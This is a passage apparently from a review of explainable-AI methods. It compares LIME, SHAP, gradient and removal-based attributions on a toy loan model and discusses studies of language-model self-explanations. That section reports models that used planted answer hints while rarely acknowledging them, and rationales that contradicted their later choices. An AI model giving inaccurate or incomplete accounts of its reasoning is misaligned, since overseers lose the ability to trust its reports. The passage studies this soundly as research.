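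The finding shows that explanations from inputs and outputs are fallible. Blaming limited access would also require evidence that methods with more access are harder to mislead, and gradient methods provide little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that saliency maps, including gradient heatmaps, can be manipulated without changing the predictions. Such maps can also remain visually plausible after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Zhang, Han and colleagues add that gradient attributions sometimes do no better than random baselines. Palacio and colleagues concede in a footnote that "non-linear approximations" are vulnerable too, and the papers they cite include the 2019 study by Dombrowski and others that produced the finding about manipulated maps.

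The gradient with respect to the input also reveals less about the inside of a network than it seems to. Anyone who can query the score precisely enough can estimate this gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring how the score changes. The two banks' networks, which agree on every query, therefore have identical gradients. A method that reads only this gradient from inside the network saves time over repeated queries, but it reveals nothing about how the network organises its calculation.

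Activations and weights add information, because they can reveal that one bank uses a single unit and the other uses two. But they can also be ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contrasts the underspecified explanations we get from behaviour, where many mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, with the overdetermined behaviour we may find inside a large network, where several pathways are each enough to produce it. Imagine a third bank whose network calculates *h* twice and uses the larger of the two identical results. Removing either copy changes nothing, so testing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters.

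Whether inputs and outputs are enough therefore depends on the claim. One query can confirm that the bank would have approved the applicant with a debt of 2, and inspecting the weights would not make this more certain. But querying cannot confirm that the network has one unit instead of two, however many queries the method makes. How well queries support a claim about general behaviour depends on whether the method made enough of them and chose the right inputs.

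Freiesleben and König write that someone may be able to fool SHAP or LIME, but not all techniques all the time. They do not prove this, but it is still a sensible reason to combine methods with different sources, since a misleading model would then have to produce matching errors in all of them.

### What methods produce

The targets differ at least as much as the sources, and each leaves something out.

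| Target | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Income +3, debt −2 | Which change would reverse the decision |
| Heatmap | A cat photograph that is brightest around the ears | Whether the shape or the colour of the ears matters |
| Rule | Refuse if income is below 4 and debt is above 2 | How close a particular applicant is to approval |
| Altered input | The same applicant with a debt of 2, whom the bank approves | Other changes that would also work |
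| Prototype | A typical refused applicant with similar figures | Which of the similarities count |
| Concept score | "Striped" raises the "zebra" score in 90 per cent of images | Where the model finds stripes in a given image |
| Text | "Your debt is too high for your income" | The amounts, and usually the evidence |

Reviews often sort explanations by their appearance. Bello and colleagues list numerical, textual, visual and example-based explanations. This can separate explanations that belong together. For example, a heatmap is visual, but it is also a list of feature weights displayed as an image.

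Two targets can be compared directly only if they are of the same type or one can be converted into the other. Some conversions work in only one direction. For example, the bank's exact rule is to approve an applicant if 2 × income − debt is at least 4. Anyone who knows the rule can generate as many successful altered inputs as they like, such as an income of 4 with a debt of 4, but nobody could work out the rule from that one altered input.

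### A conversion that loses information

A counterfactual can change both figures. If the refused applicant raises the income from 3 to 3.5 and cuts the debt from 4 to 3, *h* becomes 2 × 3.5 − 3 = 4 and the score reaches 0, so the bank approves the loan. Either change alone would raise *h* only to 3 and the score only to −0.5, so the advice is to make both.

Someone who wants to compare this with an attribution could turn it into a ranking of single features in several reasonable ways.

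- By the effect of each change alone, income and debt are tied at 0.5 points.
- By the size of the change, debt comes first, because it moves by 1 and income by 0.5.
- By the effect per unit, income comes first, with 1 point against 0.5.

The attribution of +3 for income and −2 for debt ranks income first. This ranking agrees with the counterfactual under the last rule and contradicts it under the second, although neither explanation has changed. Two methods may therefore appear to disagree only because of the conversion rule.

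All three rankings omit the amounts, the directions and the fact that the applicant needs both changes. At a bank with the same network but an approval line of −0.5, either change would be enough by itself. The same two changes would produce the same rankings at both banks, so applicants couldn't tell from a ranking whether they need one change or both.

Zhong mentions methods that combine many local counterfactuals into a measure of each feature's overall importance. Other methods use an attribution to guide the search for a counterfactual, then query the model again to check whether each candidate changes the prediction. The counterfactual therefore depends on information that the attribution lacked.

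### One display, different claims

Two explanations may look identical but mean different things. Suppose a bank publishes the rule "refuse if income is below 4 and debt is above 2". If the bank's model is a short list of rules that includes this one, the rule describes a step in the decision. If a surrogate method produced the rule by fitting it to the loan network, the rule only summarises how the network tends to behave.

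The fitted rule can look more accurate than it is. The network refuses every applicant who meets the rule's two conditions if their income and debt are both whole numbers. But it approves an applicant with an income of 3.9 and a debt of 2.1, who also meets the conditions, because 2 × 3.9 − 2.1 is 5.7, above the 4 needed for approval. Deleting the rule from the surrogate would leave the network's decisions unchanged, whereas deleting it from a rule-based model could change that model's decisions.

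Zhong's scheme therefore classifies reading a rule that the predictor uses as model interpretation, and fitting a surrogate as additional, post-hoc analysis, even if the method uses the model's internals to speed up the fitting. Readers cannot tell from the published sentence alone which of the two took place.

The word "attribution" is also ambiguous in work on language models, as *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out. A list of documents below a chatbot's answer could be corroborative, meaning that the documents support the answer, or contributive, meaning that they helped produce it. A document can support an answer even if the model never encountered it.

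### A language model's account of its own reasoning

People can also ask a language model to explain itself. A model that has just judged a patient likely to have heart disease might write that chest pain was the deciding factor. The target of this explanation is text, but its source is much harder to establish.

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far, the weights and the activations. The text so far contains the patient's details and the model's answer, but a second model could read these too and write an equally fluent rationale. The weights store general tendencies, including what the model learned in training about how doctors justify diagnoses. Only the activations that led to the answer are specific to the computation that produced it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes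 that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

Accuracy alone would not satisfy the criterion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual type of language model, because it learned to say so in training. The same paper notes that models can also misdescribe how they calculate. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers by representing them as positions on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, the sum 8 + 6 = 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, and the circle with period 20 distinguishes these numbers. If the model wrote that it had added the units and carried the one, it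 would misdescribe its mechanism, even though that method gives the right answer.

Models also leave out things that influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), by contrast, a different framing changed what models said about their internal state although their functional state stayed the same.

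A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested whether self-explanations help to predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions based on real records about matters such as heart disease and income. Other models then had to predict how each model would answer a similar question that differed in at most two features, once with its explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

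gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, removes a third of the errors. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible remarks about the topic. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma 3 models. Across five families, self-explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The other models' explanations thus provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit without access to the original model's internals.

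Mayne and colleagues regard the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage does suggest that self-explanations contain information specific to the model, but that information need not come from the activations behind the answer. If a model's weights tie age closely to heart disease, the model will tend to base its answer on age and also to mention age when asked for a reason. The weights would then be a common cause of the answer and the explanation, even if the model generated the explanation without using those activations.

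The averages also obscure serious failures, since about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one question, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that choice with a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

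Other experiments test access to internal states more directly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines a study in which the prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The original researchers measured the strength of the two "beliefs" inside the model, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. It was right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the setting, which they took as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time, so the task did not require access to the model's internal states.

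Singh and colleagues also looked at experiments in which researchers alter a model's activations and test whether it can detect the change, as Anthropic's Claude models sometimes had. This task does depend on internal states, but they found that four openly available models often mistook an unusual prompt for tampering with their activations. Those models may have registered that something was odd without identifying what it was. Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude model, so their result casts doubt on the earlier interpretation without refuting it.

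Some negative results are weaker than they look. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts as evidence against privileged access. But software normally applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, so the setting never appears in the activations, and a model could at most notice that its own words seemed improbable.

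Training can improve a model's explanations of itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned from examples to describe internal processes, and they described their own better than other models did, even more capable ones. They did not always have this ability before training. Given these results, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is too broad in claiming that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, although the claim may hold for many ordinary self-explanations. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, because an explanation that a model writes first becomes part of the text from which it produces the answer.

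*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rely on different indirect measures, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. For now, an accurate entry under "source" would list the visible text and the weights, and mark the activations behind the answer as unconfirmed. Zhong's scheme allows for this, since it records as unresolved any generated rationale that nobody can trace.

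One way around the problem is to ask for a different target. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose an altered input that would change their own prediction, which anyone can check with a single query. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' proposals also overlapped more with the reasons people gave. This may mean that larger models are better at identifying the evidence they used, as the study concludes, or it may only mean that they know more about the task.

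## Why methods with the same source and target give different answers

Two methods can query a model in the same way, both return one number per feature, and still give different numbers. A lending rule with three yes-or-no features can show why. A bank grants a loan (1) if the applicant has a high income and also has savings or a guarantor, and otherwise refuses (0). One applicant has all three and gets the loan. To find out what each feature contributed, a method can hide some of them, count a hidden feature as 0, and check the decision. Of the eight possible sets of features, only three lead to a loan: income with savings, income with a guarantor, and all three together.

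The simplest procedure removes one feature at a time. Removing the high income changes the decision from 1 to 0, so income gets 1. Removing either the savings or the guarantor changes nothing, because the other still secures the loan, so both get 0. The result is (1, 0, 0) for income, savings and guarantor. This correctly describes what would happen if the applicant lost any one of the three. But it makes savings and guarantor look irrelevant, although losing both would also change the decision to 0.

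### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also uses cases in which several features are missing. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier. The method has four steps.

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. Each part is present (1) or absent (0).
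2. Switch off parts at random to create altered inputs, and record the model's prediction for each.
3. Give each altered input *z* a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original input *x*: π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²). The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum *g* to the model's predictions *f*, by minimising the weighted squared error:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

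Here *z*′ is the list of ones and zeros for the altered input, and the sum runs over all the samples. To keep the explanation readable, LIME allows only *K* parts in *g*. It selects them with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak weights to zero. It then sets their weights with an ordinary fit and returns those weights as the explanation.

Such a list can reveal a flaw in the data that high accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on posts it had not seen. But LIME's explanation of one prediction featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of these were in the atheism class.

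Ribeiro and colleagues also mention two limits. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because every patch has that tone. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process itself introduces uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

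None of this uncertainty arises for the loan, because a computer can check all eight cases. Suppose all of them have equal weight and the fit can include a constant. The best weighted sum is then

−1/4 + 3/4 × income + 1/4 × savings + 1/4 × guarantor

The attribution is (3/4, 1/4, 1/4). For an applicant with income and savings, the formula gives 3/4 and the rule gives 1; for one with income alone, the formula gives 1/2 and the rule gives 0. No other weighted sum has a smaller total squared error over the eight cases.

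If each missing feature instead halves a case's weight, the same fit gives (8/9, 2/9, 2/9). As σ shrinks further, the result approaches (1, 0, 0), because only the cases with at most one missing feature still count. Changing LIME's width setting can therefore move the answer from the equal-weight fit to the result of removing one feature at a time. The answer also depends on whether the fit includes a constant. Ribeiro and colleagues write their weighted sum without one, which gives (5/8, 1/8, 1/8) under equal weights.

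### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP relies on Shapley values, which are calculated by adding the three features one at a time, crediting each with the change in the decision when it is added, and averaging over all possible orders. If income is added first, the loan is approved once either of the other features is added; otherwise, it is approved when income is added. Income gets the credit in four of the six possible orders, savings in one and the guarantor in one, so the Shapley values are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

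The general formula for the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*. For income, this probability is 1/6 for savings alone, 1/6 for the guarantor alone and 1/3 for both together. Adding income changes the decision in all three cases, so the sum is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3.

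Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into SHAP. They define *v*(*S*) as the model's expected prediction when one knows only the features in *S*. They also showed that LIME, three earlier Shapley methods and two methods that pass scores backwards through a network (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation) all produce an explanation of the same form:

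*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*′₁ + … + φ_M *z*′_M

Each *z*′ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is that feature's attribution, and φ₀ is a starting value. The methods differ in how they choose the φ values.

According to Lundberg and Lee's main theorem, only Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties. Local accuracy means the attributions and the starting value add up to the prediction. Missingness means an absent feature gets 0. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its attribution does not fall.

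They also found weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. A case with |*z*′| features present gets the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, |*z*′|) × |*z*′| × (*M* − |*z*′|) ]

where C(*M*, |*z*′|) is the number of sets of that size. With three features, this is 1/3 for each case with one or two features present. It is infinite for the empty case and the full case, so the fit must match them exactly. The Shapley fit for the loan therefore differs from the equal-weight fit in only one respect: it may not make errors at the two ends. This is enough to change (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Lundberg and Lee call LIME's own weights heuristic and show that they do not recover the Shapley values. The version of SHAP that uses the regression is called KernelSHAP.

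| Procedure | Income | Savings | Guarantor | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 | The change in the decision if the applicant loses only this feature |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | The average change from adding the feature, if every set of the other two is equally likely |
| Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | The average change from adding the feature, if every order of arrival is equally likely |

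All three procedures use the same rule, the same applicant and the same meaning of "absent", and all three return a weight for each feature. None of the answers is wrong. An applicant who wants to know whether the loan would still be approved without the savings can use the first row. Someone who wants to divide the decision among the features, with nothing left over, needs the third. The weights in the second row add up to 5/4, although the decision only rises from 0 to 1.

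The uniqueness theorem proves that anyone who wants the three properties must use Shapley values, but the third row is not the right answer to every question. An applicant worried about losing the savings, for example, does not need attributions that add up. The theorem also applies only after someone has decided what "absent" means.

### Three choices behind removal

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes 26 methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. The first choice determines what "absent" means, and it gives a function *F*(*x*_S) that makes a prediction from the features in *S* alone. The second gives a function *u*(*S*), the value of the behaviour for each set of features. The third is a rule that turns all the values of *u* into an explanation. Changing any one of these choices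 can change the answer for the loan.

A method could remove a feature by replacing its value with values from other applicants instead of 0. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, half have savings and half have a guarantor, independently of one another. With all three features hidden, the chance of a loan is now 3/8, and the Shapley values become (11/24, 1/12, 1/12). They add up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average of 3/8. If savings and guarantors tended to go together, the method could either preserve or break that link, and the choice would affect whether the result can be read causally.

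Some ways of removing a feature don't remove it completely. Covert and colleagues point out that a blurred photograph still shows large objects such as mountains. On tabular data, LIME removes a categorical feature by replacing its value with a different one. If an applicant has no savings, LIME would therefore change the input to one with savings, whereas setting the feature to 0 would change nothing.

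The second choice is which behaviour of the model to measure. SHAP and LIME measure the prediction, but other methods measure its error. If the applicant later fails to repay, the correct decision was 0, and every feature that helped to secure the loan made the decision worse. If the method takes the negative of the error as the value of each set of features, the Shapley values become (−2/3, −1/6, −1/6). Every sign has flipped, although the model and the removal rule are unchanged. Permutation tests measure error across a whole dataset. They shuffle one column among all the applicants and check how much the model's performance drops, so their results describe the model in general and need not match the results for any single applicant.

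The third choice is how to summarize the decisions. Removing features one at a time, fitting a line and averaging over orders are different ways to summarize the same eight decisions. Another is to add each feature alone to an empty application, which gives (0, 0, 0) because no single feature is enough for a loan. RISE, a method for images, averages the output over random sets that include the feature. If every set were equally likely, it would give (3/4, 1/2, 1/2) here. Other methods return a set of features instead of weights, such as the smallest set that secures the loan. Here two sets tie for smallest, income with savings and income with a guarantor.

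Covert and colleagues show that LIME's additive fit, with no limit on *K*, can reproduce several of these summaries with different weights. If only the full case and the cases missing one feature have nonzero weight, the fit gives the effect of removing each feature. Equal weights give Banzhaf values, a measure from the study of voting power, and Lundberg and Lee's weights give Shapley values. The three rows of the table therefore come from one procedure with three sets of weights.

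They argue that Shapley values provide the most complete explanation, but they concede that the best choice may depend on the use. One difference between Shapley and Banzhaf values appears when a bank merges features in its data. Suppose it merges savings and guarantor into a single feature called "backing", and an applicant either has both or has neither. Before the merger, savings and guarantor had a combined Shapley value of 1/3. The loan now requires income and backing, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. The combined Banzhaf value of savings and guarantor is 1/2 before and after the merger. Someone who compares two Shapley explanations therefore needs to know what was counted as one feature in each.

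### Attribution as local approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, start from LIME's idea of approximating the model near an input and extend it to methods that use gradients. An explanation *g** is the member of some class *G* of simple models that has the smallest expected error on random variations of the input:

*g** = arg min over *g* in *G* of E[ ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ) ]

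Here *x*₀ is the original input, ξ is the random variation, and ℓ measures the difference between the model *f* and the explanation. Fully specifying a method requires choosing the class of simple models, the distribution of the variations (the neighbourhood), the error measure, and the operation that combines a variation with the input, such as addition or multiplication.

Eight methods fit this description, all with linear models as the simple class. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion multiply features by 0 or 1 and compare predictions, with occlusion removing one feature at a time. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and compares gradients, and it becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients scales the whole input between zero and its actual value. If the scaled input stays very close to the actual value, the result is gradient × input, which multiplies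 each gradient by the feature's value. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, adds noise like SmoothGrad but compares predictions.

These methods can give very different answers for the small loan network from the earlier sections. Its score is 0.5 × max(0, 2 × income − debt) − 2, which is −1 for the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4. When removed features are set to 0, the methods give these results.

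| Procedure | Income | Debt | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −0.5 | The change in score per unit, for very small changes |
| Gradient × input, or integrated gradients | 3 | −2 | That rate multiplied by the applicant's figure |
| Occlusion | 1 | −2 | The actual score minus the score with this figure set to 0 |
| Shapley values | 2 | −1 | The average effect of including this figure, with the other at 0 and at its actual value |

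The attribution of +3 and −2 used as the example so far is one of several. All the methods rank income first except occlusion, which ranks debt first. Integrated gradients matches gradient × input here only because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to this applicant.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as great as the gap between the model and the best simple model for all inputs. Near the refused applicant, the formula income − 0.5 × debt − 2 reproduces the network's score exactly, but for an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 5, it gives −2.5 instead of the network's −2. If the model is itself linear, the gap is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error. For any other model, it makes sense to ask for the best linear explanation only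 after choosing a neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues also propose choosing a method by testing whether it returns the model itself when the model is simple enough to be its own explanation. If the model's score is 2 × income, the gradient is 2, which is the model's weight. Gradient × input fails the test because it returns 6 for someone with an income of 3. They therefore recommend methods like SmoothGrad and the plain gradient for continuous data, or modified versions of the methods that multiply by the input.

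This test favours methods that recover the weights because it defines success as recovering the weights. A rate of 2 per unit and a total contribution of 6 are both correct for the same score. Someone who wants to know how much of the score came from income needs the 6, and would learn little about this applicant from the 2, which is the same for everyone.

Their experiments reveal a similar problem with evaluation, because each group of methods did best on the test that resembled its own procedure. They took 100 predictions from a neural network trained to estimate life expectancy and changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the predictions if the ranking is good. The methods based on removal or scaling did best when they replaced the features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added small amounts of noise instead.

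### How often practitioners see disagreement

Before this theory appeared, Han and Lakkaraju had worked on a study of how often such differences occur in practice, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). It reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four said that importance values were not directly comparable across methods, and looked instead for disagreement in the top features, their order and their signs.

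The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top *k* features of two explanations: the share that both lists contain (feature agreement), the share that also have the same rank (rank agreement), the share that also have the same sign (sign agreement), and the share that also have the same rank and sign. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of a chosen set of features. In the loan network, whether occlusion and Shapley values agree depends on the measure. For *k* = 2, they have perfect feature and sign agreement, but their rank agreement is 0 and their rank correlation is −1 because they put income and debt in opposite orders.

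Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models for four datasets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The datasets contained records of criminal defendants (COMPAS, seven features), records of German loan applicants (twenty features), news articles, and photographs.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but it could not have fallen below 0.6, because any two lists of the top five out of seven features share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more about the German loan applicants. For news articles, most pairs of methods had the same word at the same rank in less than a tenth of the top eleven positions.

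The highest and lowest rank correlations both came from photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of about 0.90 when the features were whole regions of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. These figures come from different pairs of methods, so they cannot show how much of the difference is due to feature size.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues' theory predicts this, because one method in each pair is a limiting case of the other and the two pairs measure different things. The lending rule is a very simple model, yet its three attributions differ without any of them being false. Complex models may also lead the methods to "differently false explanations",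 as Krishna and colleagues suggested, but the six measures cannot separate such errors from differences in what the methods calculate.

In the last part of the study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations of predictions by the COMPAS network and rated 68 per cent of the pairs as mostly or completely disagreeing. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third concerned a match with their own intuition, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP are better for data in tables. None of these reasons identifies the question the explanation was supposed to answer.

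The study's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or expressed no idea how to resolve disagreements. The figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measures such as fidelity. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, although the interviews also suggest that the problem was familiar.

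One response was to change the models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. In the lending example, if the bank replaced its rule with a score that added points for income, savings and guarantor, all three procedures in the first table would return those points. They would agree because the bank had changed its lending policy, and their agreement would not show which procedure had been right about the old one.

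*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a single explanation provides no tangible information about how a model decides unless we assume that the model is simple or stable near the input. For example, a bank that looked only at income would also produce the attribution (1, 0, 0). The Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) rule out that bank, but a score that added 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the others would also produce them. Someone who knew that the model was additive could reconstruct it from these values. But the paper's claim is too strong if the method is exact and the reader knows the procedure, because (1, 0, 0) then still establishes that this applicant could have lost the savings and kept the loan.

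### Calibration on altered inputs

Most models return a probability instead of a yes or no, which adds another source of variation. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the predictions to which it assigns 80 per cent probability are correct. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that common classifiers for tables and images are poorly calibrated on the altered inputs that explanation methods use. For example, a classifier may be much more confident in its prediction for a greyed-out photograph than its accuracy on such images justifies.

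They measure the value of a set of features by how much it reduces the model's error across a dataset, using the standard training loss for classifiers. This value splits into three parts:

value of *S* = baseline bias + information about the correct answer − calibration error

The baseline bias depends on how the model behaves when every feature is missing. The information term measures how much the prediction from *S* reveals about the correct answer. Poor calibration lowers the measured value of *S*, even if its features are highly informative.

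Decker and colleagues propose a correction called ReCalX, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a number called the temperature before softmax turns them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. ReCalX learns separate temperatures for different shares of missing features, using altered examples whose correct answers are known.

Suppose a two-class model gives one class a raw score 3 points higher than the other for the full input, so that class has a probability of about 95 per cent. Removing one feature reduces the lead to 2 points and the probability to 88 per cent, so the feature accounts for 7 percentage points. If the temperature is 1 for the full input but 2 for the altered one, the second probability becomes 73 per cent and the feature accounts for 22 percentage points, although the raw scores and the preferred class are the same as before.

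The mathematics offers less reassurance about individual explanations. Let φ* be the attribution that a perfectly calibrated model would produce. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

mean squared difference between φ and φ* ≤ 2 × largest calibration error + √(8 log(1/δ))

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the last term is about 4.9. But a Shapley value for a probability always lies between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and the mean squared difference can't exceed 4. The bound therefore rules nothing out at this confidence level, even with no calibration error.

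The case for ReCalX depends on experiments instead. Decker and colleagues report that ReCalX reduced calibration error on altered inputs, made explanations more robust, and identified features that mattered more for the model's performance. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), which presented an earlier version of the method, reports that explanations agreed more with people and located objects in images more accurately. Like the match with the pathologist's drawing, these last two results do not show that a heatmap is faithful to the model.

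As with artificial inputs in general, whether the correction improves an explanation depends on what someone wants to know. A developer looking for bugs would want the deployed model's overconfident output, whereas a doctor who wants to know how much evidence each symptom provides might prefer the corrected version. The two attributions would differ even if the method, removal rule and summary were the same.

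### How much detail a comparison needs

"LIME fits a local linear model" is too coarse a description of a procedure, since it covers (1, 0, 0), (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) and everything between. Covert and colleagues' three choices describe a procedure much better, but not always fully. They report that L2X and REAL-X share all three choices and still generate different explanations, because they train an auxiliary model differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) name five choices: the meaning of a feature's absence, the reference input, the path between reference and actual input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule by which a method passes a score back through a network. They propose that researchers report such assumptions with every attribution.

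A useful description of a method separates the quantity it is meant to calculate from the way it estimates that quantity. Adding more detail does not always make a comparison more informative, because almost any two methods would look different if described by their complete program code. With seven features, Krishna and colleagues could check all 128 sets of features and calculate exact Shapley values. The German loan data has twenty features and therefore over a million sets, so they used 3,000 samples to estimate the same quantity. Any gap between such an estimate and the exact value is an error that more samples should reduce. More samples would not remove the difference between a Shapley value and the effect of removing one feature, because these are different quantities.

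The description is therefore detailed enough when two people who follow it, with the same model and unlimited computing time, must get the same numbers. For the methods in this section, it must state what counts as one feature, what replaces an absent feature, and which output the method measures, including any recalibration. It must also state which altered inputs the method uses, how it weights them, and whether the fit has a constant or a limit on the number of features. Sample sizes and random settings belong in a separate entry, because they help readers judge whether a remaining difference is just noise.

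Sarpong and Commey call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. This is true when nobody has said what the attribution is for. But if the applicant asks about the effect of losing only the savings, 0 is correct, and 1/4 and 1/6 are wrong.

The three unifying frameworks also cover different methods. DeepLIFT shares Lundberg and Lee's additive form, but Han and colleagues find that neither it nor the heatmap methods Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation are local approximations in their sense. Plain gradients and integrated gradients fit Han and colleagues' framework but are not on Covert and colleagues' list, because they don't remove features. Permutation tests are on that list but don't explain individual predictions, so the other two frameworks don't cover them.

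None of the three covers counterfactuals, prototypes, concept scores, circuits or generated text as complete methods. These methods can still use removal, for instance when researchers switch off an attention head to test a circuit, but removal does not produce the account of what each head does. The applicant with all three features would lose the loan without the income, or without both the savings and the guarantor. These are two counterfactuals, and a list of one weight per feature cannot show that the second requires removing two features together.

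## Causal and non-causal explanations

Suppose a bank approves a loan for an applicant with a high income, savings and a guarantor, but would have refused it without the income. Suppose also that most people the bank approves own a car, though owning one makes no difference to the decision. The causal status of a result depends on whether it supports a claim about what made a difference to the decision, like the one about income, or only a claim about what is common among approved applicants. Philosophers disagree about what makes a claim causal and whether an explanation has to be causal.

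### Two accounts of causal explanation

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1986 that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which contains its causes, their causes, and so on. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) builds a formal framework on this view. The causal history of a refused loan includes the applicant's debt, the old records that shaped the model's weights, and the manager who set the approval line. On Lewis's account, one can explain the refusal by mentioning any of these, although someone who already knows about the debt may prefer to hear about the manager.

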